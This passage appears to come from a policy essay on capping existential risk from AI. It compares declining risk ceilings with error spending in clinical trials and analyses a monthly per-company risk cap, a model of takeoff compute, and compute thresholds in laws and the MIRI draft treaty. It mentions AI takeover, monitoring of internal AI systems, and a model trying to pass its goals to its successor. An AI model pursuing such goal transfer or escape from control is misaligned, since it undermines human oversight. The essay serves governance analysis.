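When the total is unknown, statisticians can estimate it and update the estimate, or fall back on the calendar. Lan and Lachin (1990), in *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial*, estimate t from the total time that patients have spent in the trial. If the death rate is constant, this estimate tends to be slightly low, which errs on the side of caution. If the trial ends with less data than planned, statisticians can set t to 1 at the final analysis and spend the rest of the error budget. Otherwise, with 400 of a planned 628 deaths, for example, the O'Brien-Fleming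 type of spending function would have released only 0.014 of the 0.05.

Another method avoids estimating the total until the end. In Merck's example, once testing for benefit begins, the trial spends 0.001 at each half-yearly look and keeps the rest of its 0.025 error budget until it has both enough events and enough follow-up. The chance of detecting a real benefit is 88 percent, two percentage points lower than with the standard design.

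### Changing the schedule after seeing results

A committee that sees a promising result might add looks at the data, hoping to catch the results when they happen to be favorable. The trial's error guarantee does not fully protect against this. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that the guarantee holds for unplanned looks only if their timing is independent of the results.

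In practice, the damage is usually small. DeMets and Lan report that with the two common types of function, a committee could more than double the frequency of looks after seeing a strong trend and barely change the total error. They also cite a 1992 study by Michael Proschan and colleagues, which found that someone trying as hard as possible to abuse a spending function could double the error rate. With the most commonly used functions, however, even deliberately timed looks did no more harm than could reasonably happen by accident.

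This reassurance applies to smooth functions, where an extra look a few weeks later releases only a little more error. It applies much less well to a ceiling that drops every January, because moving a training run by a few weeks can greatly change the limit it faces. Trials also have independent committees that review the results and recommend whether to stop, whereas an AI developer typically sees its own test results first and decides when to train the next model.

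Changing the planned amount of data is more dangerous than changing the dates. According to ICH, the chance of a false positive can more than double if a trial adjusts its target number of patients in response to the treatment effect seen so far and the analysis ignores the adjustment. An AI rule that measured progress against an estimated total would need similar protection against convenient revisions of that total.

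### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a clinical trial, AI development has no planned end. DeMets and Lan say that any properly designed trial will have estimated its total information, but nobody knows whether AI is now at t = 0.2 or t = 0.9. A government could declare an endpoint, such as the end of the takeoff, but it would probably misjudge how far away that is by more than the heart trial's planners misjudged the number of deaths.

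The lack of an end also limits the shape of the schedule. An O'Brien-Fleming schedule keeps 89 percent of its error budget for the second half of a trial. That might suit an AI takeoff better than the halving schedule does if most of the danger comes near the end. But saving most of the budget for the last stage requires being able to recognise that stage. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) covers newer statistical methods that can control false positives without a planned end, but these methods still need a known probability model of the results that chance alone could produce.

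A trial also has a countable unit, such as patient deaths. Doctors rarely dispute how many patients have died, even when they dispute the cause of a death. AI capability has no comparable unit.

Statisticians also control how much error they spend. Because they assign patients at random, they can calculate how the results would vary if the treatment did nothing, and can choose a threshold that an ineffective treatment would pass by chance with a probability of 0.0056. An AI regulator can write 0.0056 into a rule but can only estimate the actual hazard, which depends on the systems and on how people use them.

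A clinical trial accrues error only when someone tests the data, so in the terms used for AI, its error behaves like a step hazard. A trial that waits a year without testing uses none of its error budget and can safely keep all of it. Skipping an assessment of an AI system, however, does not reduce the system's state hazard.

Finally, a false positive is a wrong conclusion that people can often correct. Patients may die because they took a useless drug in place of a good one, but later studies can reveal the mistake and regulators can withdraw the drug. Medicine can therefore tolerate a 5 percent error rate across many trials, but that rate is no guide to the right budget for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

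## A proposed cap of one percent risk per company per month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government limit how much existential risk each leading AI company may create in a month, and gave 1 percent as an example. The cap has no schedule for falling, so it is not a declining ceiling. But few other proposals put a number on permitted AI risk, and Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since worked out what a ceiling of about that size would achieve. His results show how little one can infer about total risk from a limit on monthly risk.

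The group wrote the proposal in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The group had already published a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. "We're not exactly de-growthers," its head, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor about that plan.

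The risk cap is the most demanding of the four options in the August proposal. The others are a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, and a rule on the age of the models that companies use for AI research. The AI Futures Project regards these three as rough substitutes for limiting risk itself, but would start with them because they need less preparation.

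### How assessors would apply the cap

Several outside organisations would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate how much existential risk the company will create over a coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of the estimates with the cap.

A company over the cap could comply by slowing down, switching to safer algorithms that need ten times as much computing power, or paying for closer monitoring of the AI systems it runs internally. If it caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, it could withdraw that model until it had a fix. Under a rule that only limits computing power for research, the measures other than slowing down would not count toward compliance.

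The AI Futures Project calls its own example cap of 1 percent per company per month "enormously high". The US aviation regulator allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1 percent risk spread over the hours in a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate, and the risk here is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The group still thinks companies might struggle to stay under 1 percent because AI would change so fast during a takeoff.

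It also concedes several weaknesses:

- The cap depends on accurate numbers, and METR's existing outside assessment of AI companies contains no numerical risk estimates.
- Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a badly run cap could displace rules that are harder to game.
- A hostile government could punish a company it disliked, because nobody can prove that a judgment about risk was biased.
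- A company that only has to keep next month's risk low has little reason to fund research that pays off years later. Assessors may also miss the danger from rivals who steal or copy its models.

Deciding when a takeover has happened is also difficult. A takeover could involve many steps, from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of a billion people. The AI Futures Project prefers an early threshold because governments may be powerless by the time AI crosses a late one. Under a monthly cap, the definition also determines which month the risk counts towards. A system that companies deploy in March might gain irreversible control in September, and if assessors counted the risk in September, they would approve the March deployment.

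### Where the 1 percent comes from

In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at the frontier, the cap reduces that chance to about 40 percent. The proposal does not show the calculation, but the numbers fit a simple one. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51. Dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.0095 per company per month, or roughly 1 percent.

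However, the takeoff lasts 18 months only if there is no cap. The year of delay that China's lag allows would stretch it to 30 months, and keeping the total risk at 40 percent would then require a cap of 0.57 percent a month. A cap left at 1 percent would allow more total risk the more it slowed AI down. Over 30 months, three companies could together accumulate a hazard of 0.90, which means up to a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 42 percent over 18 months.

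The total also depends on the number of companies. A fourth company with its own 1 percent monthly cap would raise the permitted chance over 18 months from 42 to 51 percent. A single cap for the whole industry would avoid this, but then someone would have to divide it among competitors.

### Why the maximum would be above 1 percent

The 1 percent is an average. The AI Futures Project expects the early part of a takeoff to be less dangerous than the later part, so it says the monthly maximum "would be set higher". It does not say how much higher, or whether the maximum would change during the takeoff.

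Suppose each company creates a risk of 0.2 percent a month for the first year. Each could then create a risk of about 2.4 percent a month for the last six months and keep the total at 40 percent. A government that set the cap at 2.4 percent for all 18 months would permit a 73 percent chance of catastrophe, almost the same as the 75 percent that the group expects with no rule. To hold the total at 40 percent in this case, the cap would have to rise from 0.2 percent to 2.4 percent after the first year instead of declining.

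A rising cap results from how the group chooses its target. The group asks how low the United States could push the risk on its own while staying ahead of China, and the most capable systems are the hardest to make safe. The United States could tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up. The limit would therefore depend more on China's behaviour than on the date or the level of AI capability, and it might loosen just when AI was becoming most dangerous.

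### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example and adds a model of how a company uses its computing power. At full speed, half of the company's compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The company's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. It advances at a speed of

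φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

Because of the square root, four times the compute doubles the speed of research. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, because better models are better at AI research. Over 18 months, compute grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and better models multiply that by ten, so research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began. This is why the second half of the capability range takes only three months.

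Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later system. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)

where h is state hazard and k is step hazard. Both rise with capability. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Extra compute speeds up safety research, but with steeply diminishing returns. Moving all of the company's compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

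At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, even with the protection from safety research. A hazard that stayed at 1.20 for a month would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe in that month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

Gan then adds two limits. The first is the monthly ceiling of 4.92 percent for all companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each for three companies. The second is the 12-month limit on delay, which applies at every level of capability because a rival could overtake at any of them.

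### Which inputs are judgments

Almost all of the model's inputs are illustrative or assumed. The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the year of delay come from an example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration. Gan assumed how research speeds up, how the danger divides between state and step hazard, and how much of the danger comes late. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), calls the result a scenario built from risk judgments and says that it does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. As a check on one input, the paper cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show at least 73 percent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the model.

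The most important input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure. He treated the group's risk cap as if it were a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with compute frozen and safety research continuing at its usual share. He then solved for the productivity at which the pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The pause has to cut all later hazard to 36 percent of its former level, which takes the total from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.02, and the new total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk. Gan's figure that a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard comes from this calculation.

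The 8.3 percent figure is thus a guess about the effect of an untried policy, converted using a different policy that the AI Futures Project did not describe. The formulas are still useful because readers can substitute another figure. In the results below, a productivity of 1 means 8.3 percent a month, and a productivity of 0.5 means research produces half as much knowledge.

Many people would also start from a lower risk than 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

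### The least productive safety research that would do

A regulator who promises both a risk ceiling and a deadline is betting that safety research will be productive enough to meet them. Gan's calculation, which applies to every possible policy, shows how large that bet is.

The final system's unprotected state hazard of 2.82 a month is 57 times the ceiling, so it has to halve 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research and its productivity is 1, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff may last at most 30 months, so safety research needs a productivity of at least 0.57 (17.2 divided by 30) to finish in time. If its productivity is lower, pausing, slowing or reordering the work cannot meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

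The actual requirement is higher, because a company that used every chip for safety would never finish the takeoff. The calculation also leaves out step hazard. But it assumes that all of the final system's protection must come from knowledge, so a less dangerous design would need less knowledge.

A longer takeoff barely changes the minimum productivity. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff to 36 months and adjusts the ceiling so that compliance still takes a year of delay, the minimum drops only from 0.57 to 0.50. A lower starting risk doesn't help either if the ceiling shrinks in the same proportion, because the minimum depends on the ratio between the two.

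### Learning first

Under Gan's main policy, *learn-then-replay*, the company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

The second part takes a smaller share of the company's compute because the total has quadrupled in the meantime. An eighth of the company's chips is now enough for capability research that would have needed half of them a year earlier. The other seven eighths can be used for safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

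This policy meets both commitments if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 percent. At a productivity of 1, that chance is 2 percent. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether another policy would meet both commitments.

Under this plan, customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received at full speed. A company seems unlikely to survive that long without revenue, and Gan does not model how it would pay for its chips. A regulator who is confident that productivity is at least 1 could choose a version with smaller losses for customers. The version with the smallest loss stops development for 7.5 months and leaves customers 39 percent of compute afterwards, so they lose 4.1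 percent of five-year value. It also leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, because it does only enough safety research to meet the ceiling.

### Complying with the ceiling while most of the risk remains

Learn-then-replay is far stricter than the ceiling requires. One of Gan's simulated companies reaches the ceiling in month 13 and then slows down just enough to stay there. It also obeys the rule and finishes within the deadline, but its chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent.

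By month 13 the company has accumulated a hazard of about 0.20. It then spends almost 17 months at 0.0492 a month, which adds 0.83. The total of 1.03 is only a quarter less than the 1.39 at full speed.

The table compares four policies at a productivity of 1. The last three all use the full year of delay.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Stays under the monthly ceiling? | Compute for customers |
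|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | No | 45% |
| Slow down only at the ceiling | 64.5% | Yes | 45% |
| Pause capability research for the first year and move its compute to safety, then replay | 15% | No | 45% in the pause, more afterwards |
| Learn-then-replay with all spare compute in safety | 2% | Yes | None for 30 months |

A regulator who enforced the monthly ceiling would accept the policy with a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe and reject the one with 15 percent. In Gan's model, the early pause breaks the ceiling only in about the last three weeks, when the hazard climbs to 0.13 a month. Under the other policy, the company's hazard never exceeds 0.0492 a month, but it stays near that level for well over a year. This seems to me the strongest evidence against using a monthly rate as the only limit, and it does not depend much on the exact inputs. A rule based only on the highest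 month does not account for how many other months are nearly as high.

The slow company does worse when safety research is less productive. If research is half as productive as assumed, and Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the slow company's chance is 82 percent. If he leaves the hazards alone, full speed carries a 93.5 percent chance, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. Whether the ceiling helps or hurts therefore depends on which comparison seems more natural. The slow company misses the 12-month deadline in both cases.

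### Whether to slow down early or late

The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when extra time is most useful. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares because they add most of the extra time while AI capability is still low. It wants to slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

In Gan's main scenario, a pause reduces hazard more the earlier it happens. A month's pause reduces total hazard by the knowledge gained in that month times all the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of keeping the current system for another month. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.12. Later, there is less hazard left to prevent and the current system is more dangerous to keep, so a pause helps less. After month 15.9, a pause increases total hazard.

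Setting compute shares therefore lowers the risk. If a company uses 25 percent of its compute for safety research and 7.7 percent for capability research, the takeoff lasts the same 30 months, but the chance of catastrophe is 16 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for the company that slows only at the ceiling.

The result assumes that safety research does not become more productive as AI improves and that lessons from weak systems still protect people from strong ones. If productivity triples over the takeoff, and Gan resets each rule to use a year of delay, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent under the ceiling and 12 percent under the compute shares. That supports the AI Futures Project's case for delaying late in the takeoff. If instead half of the knowledge no longer applies by the end, the chance is 77 percent under the ceiling, slightly worse than at full speed, and 28 percent under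 the compute shares. Learn-then-replay also does worse, since it would then need a productivity of 1.07 for both promises to hold.

With tripled productivity alone, the best time to start a single 12-month pause is still the first day. Both changes together move the best start to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. Starting early therefore seems safer, though that could change if AI made safety research ten times as productive instead of three.

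### One company's restraint

All these results assume that every company complies. In his paper on competition between AI companies, Gan models three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for commercial leadership. Each gains from finishing earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If they race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance to 4 percent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

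Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it does not supply such a rule, and each company in Gan's model gains as much from racing as before.

### From a monthly ceiling to a total

Gan's ceiling permits a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months, slightly worse than the 75 percent at full speed. The same happens with lower starting risks. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent, Gan's matching ceiling is 0.0102 a month, which guarantees only that the total risk won't exceed 26 percent. When the risk at full speed is 10 percent, the guaranteed limit is 10.5 percent. A ceiling loose enough to meet the deadline also permits the full-speed risk, because the takeoff lasts longer.

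Even if the ceiling halves every year, it permits a 62 percent chance of catastrophe over the 30 months of the takeoff. The permitted hazard is 0.59 in the first year and totals 1.18 over all years, which corresponds to a 69 percent chance of catastrophe.

The lower ceiling would also be harder to meet. By the third year it would be 0.0123 a month, so the final system's hazard would have to halve two more times. The minimum productivity of safety research would rise from 0.57 to 0.77, and learn-then-replay would need about 0.90 instead of 0.69.

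A cumulative budget of 0.51, by contrast, limits the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent however long the takeoff lasts. The company that slows only at the ceiling would exhaust it in month 20, before the takeoff ended. The early pause would use 0.16 and learn-then-replay only 0.02, so both would comply. The budget would still work only if safety research were productive, and assessors would have to add up their estimates over years, including any early ones that later proved wrong.

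A government could divide the same budget by date, with 0.255 for the first year, 0.128 for the second and 0.064 for the third. If the productivity of safety research is 1, learn-then-replay would stay within these limits because it incurs little hazard in any year. At a productivity of 0.69, it would use about 0.056 in the third year, most of that year's allowance. If the takeoff began a year later than the government assumed, the last six months would fall in year four, when the allowance is 0.032, and the same careful company would exceed it.

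## Training compute as the measure: company test intervals and legal thresholds

A ceiling tied to training compute, like others tied to milestones, works well if takeoff starts late. No major AI company or government has adopted such a ceiling, but companies have used compute to decide when to retest a model, and legislators use it to decide which models a law covers. Their experience shows how well compute works as a measure of progress.

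### How much growth between tests

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in *effective compute*, even during a training run, and every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half as many operations, a training run of a given size that uses it counts double.

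OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. According to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes it, OpenAI promised to test each time effective compute doubled during training. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts an already trained model.

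How often these rules require a test depends on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by another 3 or 6 each year.

| Rise in effective compute between tests | Compute grows 5x, algorithms stand still | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
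| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

Anthropic chose its test interval together with a safety margin. It aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at one test can have four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

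That margin also has to cover improvements made without another large training run, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If these amounted to a factor of 3 a year, three months of them would amount to a factor of 1.3, which fits within the margin. At a factor of 6 a year, they would amount to 1.6, which exceeds it. The three-month limit is there to catch such gains, which can make a company's system more capable even in a year without a large training run.

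Anthropic's rule required a test whenever either limit was reached. The preferred rule in Merck's guide to clinical trials instead requires both enough time and enough data before anyone looks at the results. The difference makes sense because looking at a trial too early uses up error budget, while an extra safety test takes only time and money.

### Why the fixed intervals disappeared

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not support so precise a number.

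The next versions kept the fourfold interval but described it cautiously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls measuring effective compute an open research question. The company planned to track a model's performance on a weighted mix of data from relevant fields, such as coding and science, and estimate how much more compute an older model would have needed to match it. It had no such metric for fine-tuning and similar gains, so it counted months instead.

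The July 2026 version has no compute interval but keeps a calendar limit, which began as a stopgap for what the compute interval missed. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

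OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties measurement of dangerous capabilities to each deployment it covers. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning now unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so better models arrive more often. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, replaced the first version's numbers with a plan to test regularly and to check any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

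Nine of the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include provisions on how often to test. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, each signatory defines and justifies its own trigger points for lighter tests. The code suggests time, training compute, stages of development, user access and inference compute as possible bases. This gives companies flexibility, but a regulator could not easily base a common ceiling on these trigger points, because two companies with identical models could be at different ones.

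### How fast algorithms improve

The gap between raw and effective compute depends on how fast algorithms improve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

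The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold improvement per year. Some later estimates reach sixfold or more. The estimates differ partly because those based on test scores include the gains from fine-tuning, while those based on how well a model predicts text leave most of them out.

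Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the average rate of threefold a year. That average is therefore a poor guide to the next year's progress, and AI systems that do AI research could change it.

### Thresholds in the law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

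California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26.

None of these laws sets a declining risk ceiling. Crossing the compute threshold subjects a model or its developer to a set of duties, but a model trained with a thousand times more compute faces no lower limit on risk. A legislature could add thresholds at 10^27 operations, 10^28 and so on, each with a lower risk limit, but a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

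If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in three years using about 4 × 10^24, far below California's threshold. If they improve sixfold a year, 5 × 10^23 would be enough. To keep covering models of the same capability, legislators would have to divide the threshold by 3 or 6 every year.

Many people who follow these laws worry instead that a fixed threshold will come to cover many companies far behind the frontier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, in three years they will use 125 times as much compute as today's. Someone who wants to regulate only the leading developers would therefore raise the threshold, while someone concerned about a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, would lower it. The second view is more relevant to a ceiling on catastrophic risk, because a model that can help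 build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears, except to the extent that defences have improved.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold without a new law, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Either procedure could allow the threshold to be changed for convenience, much as a clinical trial's sponsor might revise its target number of patients after seeing early results.

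### The MIRI draft treaty

The MIRI draft relies most heavily on compute thresholds. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23, and requires advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors for anything above 10^22. Companies already exceed the highest limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

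A technical body can propose new thresholds, but any member of an executive council can veto them. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately. That change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Suppose researchers find another algorithm as important as the transformer. The director-general could cut the main limit from 10^24 operations to 1.4 × 10^23 the same day. The two governments would then have a month to confirm the cut. If either refused, the limit would return to 10^24, and developers could train models that would have needed 7.2 × 10^24 operations under the old methods.

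The treaty therefore relies mainly on preventing algorithmic progress. It bans research that would make frontier AI more capable, and limits approved training runs above 10^22 operations to methods on an official list. Without the research ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that limit would have to fall to 0.6 of an H100 after three years to give the same assurance.

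A government that adopted a declining ceiling based on compute would probably not ban research, so it would need a way to count the results.

### One model's compute and the industry's total

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. This means all the compute that went into one model, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, rather than the industry's total across all models.

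A risk ceiling could depend on the industry's total training compute or on the compute used to train the largest model. If ten companies each train a model with 10^25 operations, the total rises from 10^25 after the first model to 10^26 after the tenth, but the most compute used for any one model stays at 10^25. A ceiling that halves with each tenfold rise in the total would halve over that period, while one tied to the largest model would not change.

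The largest training run and the total compute of all runs grow at almost the same rate while compute grows quickly. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, four successive annual runs use 1, 5, 25 and 125 units. Their total is 156, only a quarter more than the last run alone. If growth then stalls and companies keep training one 125-unit model a year, the largest run stays the same size, but the total rises tenfold in about eleven years. A ceiling based on the total halves once in that time.

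The industry total thus keeps rising slowly during a stall, so a ceiling tied to it keeps falling, which helps somewhat against state hazard. But the total also counts a hundred small models for weather forecasting or translation the same as one large, possibly dangerous model, so the training compute of the largest model is a better guide to step hazard.

### A ceiling that halves with each tenfold rise

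Suppose, then, that a government ties the ceiling to the largest training run so far and halves it with each tenfold rise, sliding smoothly between the steps. If compute has grown by a factor of G, the ceiling stands at

2^(−log₁₀ G)

of its starting level. Compute that grows fivefold a year grows 125-fold in three years. The base-10 logarithm of 125 is 2.10, so the ceiling has halved 2.1 times and stands at 23 percent. For effective compute, G also includes the gains from better algorithms. The last column of the table shows what happens if the largest runs stop growing but algorithms keep improving.

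| The ceiling follows | Growth per year | Growth in three years | Ceiling after three years | Ceiling if runs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 5x | 125x | 23% | 100% |
| Effective compute, algorithms improve 3x a year | 15x | 3,375x | 9% | 37% |
| Effective compute, algorithms improve 6x a year | 30x | 27,000x | 5% | 20% |

After three years, the ceiling based on raw compute permits 2.7 times as much hazard from the same AI systems as the one based on effective compute with threefold progress, and five times as much as the one with sixfold progress. Companies would have good reason to argue for the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, since choosing between these two reasonable estimates changes the limit by almost a factor of two. The interval from Ho and colleagues alone would put the ceiling between 5 and 14 percent.

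The difference is larger if AI starts speeding up its own development. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a ceiling based on effective compute falls by 48 percent a year, almost exactly as fast as under the schedule that halves it every January. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year and the ceiling falls by 73 percent. A ceiling based on raw compute falls by 28 percent in both cases if the acceleration comes entirely from better algorithms.

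Gan's 18-month takeoff is an extreme case of this. If the largest training run grows eightfold, as the company's total compute does, a ceiling based on raw compute does not halve once. In the last and most dangerous three months, it drops by only 10 percent. A yearly ceiling at least falls on schedule during a burst of progress, which raw compute hardly reflects.

A compute-based ceiling can also fail to keep the total risk finite, even if compute never stops growing. If the ceiling halves with each tenfold rise in compute, it is proportional to 1/compute^0.3. The total stays finite if compute grows by a constant percentage each year. But if chips, electricity or money become scarce and the largest training run grows by only a constant amount each year, the ceiling eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^0.3, where t is time, which is too slow for a finite total. A fixed risk allowance for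 each tenfold rise in compute would avoid this.

### More capability from less training

A more capable model can take less compute to train than a less capable one, although the example so far has assumed that it takes more, even if better algorithms reduce the amount. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and could get a better result from a smaller initial run.

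A ceiling tied to the newest model's training compute would have risen when GPT-5 came out. Tying it to the largest training run so far would avoid this, but the ceiling would then stay at the level set by GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Effective compute might have reflected the advance if the measure included post-training. Anthropic's 2025 definition compared models at the end of their initial training, and the six-month limit covered later gains.

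*Distillation* also weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with far fewer operations. The EU AI Act partly deals with this by counting the compute used to generate training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

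How much distillation matters depends on whom the ceiling applies to. If it covers the whole industry, training the large model has already lowered it, and a distilled copy adds little new at the frontier. The copy does add state hazard, since more people can run a dangerous system cheaply. If each company has its own ceiling, a company could get around the rule by copying a rival's abilities with a small training run and keeping the looser limit of a company that had never trained a large model.

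A count of training operations does not include *inference compute*, the computing power that a model uses when it runs. A model that spends an hour on a problem can solve things that it would miss in a second, and a developer can increase that time without further training. Scher and colleagues regard OpenAI's reasoning models, which work this way, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. They warn that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could undermine their treaty with little notice.

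### What compute still offers

Compute remains the usual threshold in law despite these gaps. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they chose compute because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities. Under their treaty, anyone who plans a run above 10^22 operations has to report the expected total before starting, along with the code and the training data. A ceiling based on capability could fall only after someone had built and tested the system that triggered the change, and the step hazard might already have occurred by then.

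A numerical threshold is also harder to argue about than a descriptive one. The draft compares its thresholds with the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union set in 1974 for underground nuclear tests. Developers could still try to lower their operation count, for example by switching to less precise arithmetic. The draft therefore counts operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, and uses the higher figure.

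Effective compute tracks danger more closely than raw compute because it includes better algorithms, but it loses much of raw compute's advantage. It is based on how well the model performs, so the result depends on the developer's choice of tests and comparison model, and developers can only estimate it before training. In practice it is a capability score expressed in units of compute. A regulator could use raw compute to decide which planned runs need approval, and tests of the finished model to decide how far the ceiling falls. The raw compute threshold would have to be low enough to include efficient models, so assessors would also spend time on many harmless ones.

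Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips can be recognised by their buildings and power consumption, and that intelligence agencies could probably find centres with about 10,000. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 10,000 of these chips would have to run undetected for almost ten months to complete 10^26 operations, but for only three days to complete 10^24. Better algorithms also make training easier to hide. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 for the same job two years from now.

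## A risk limit for each model release

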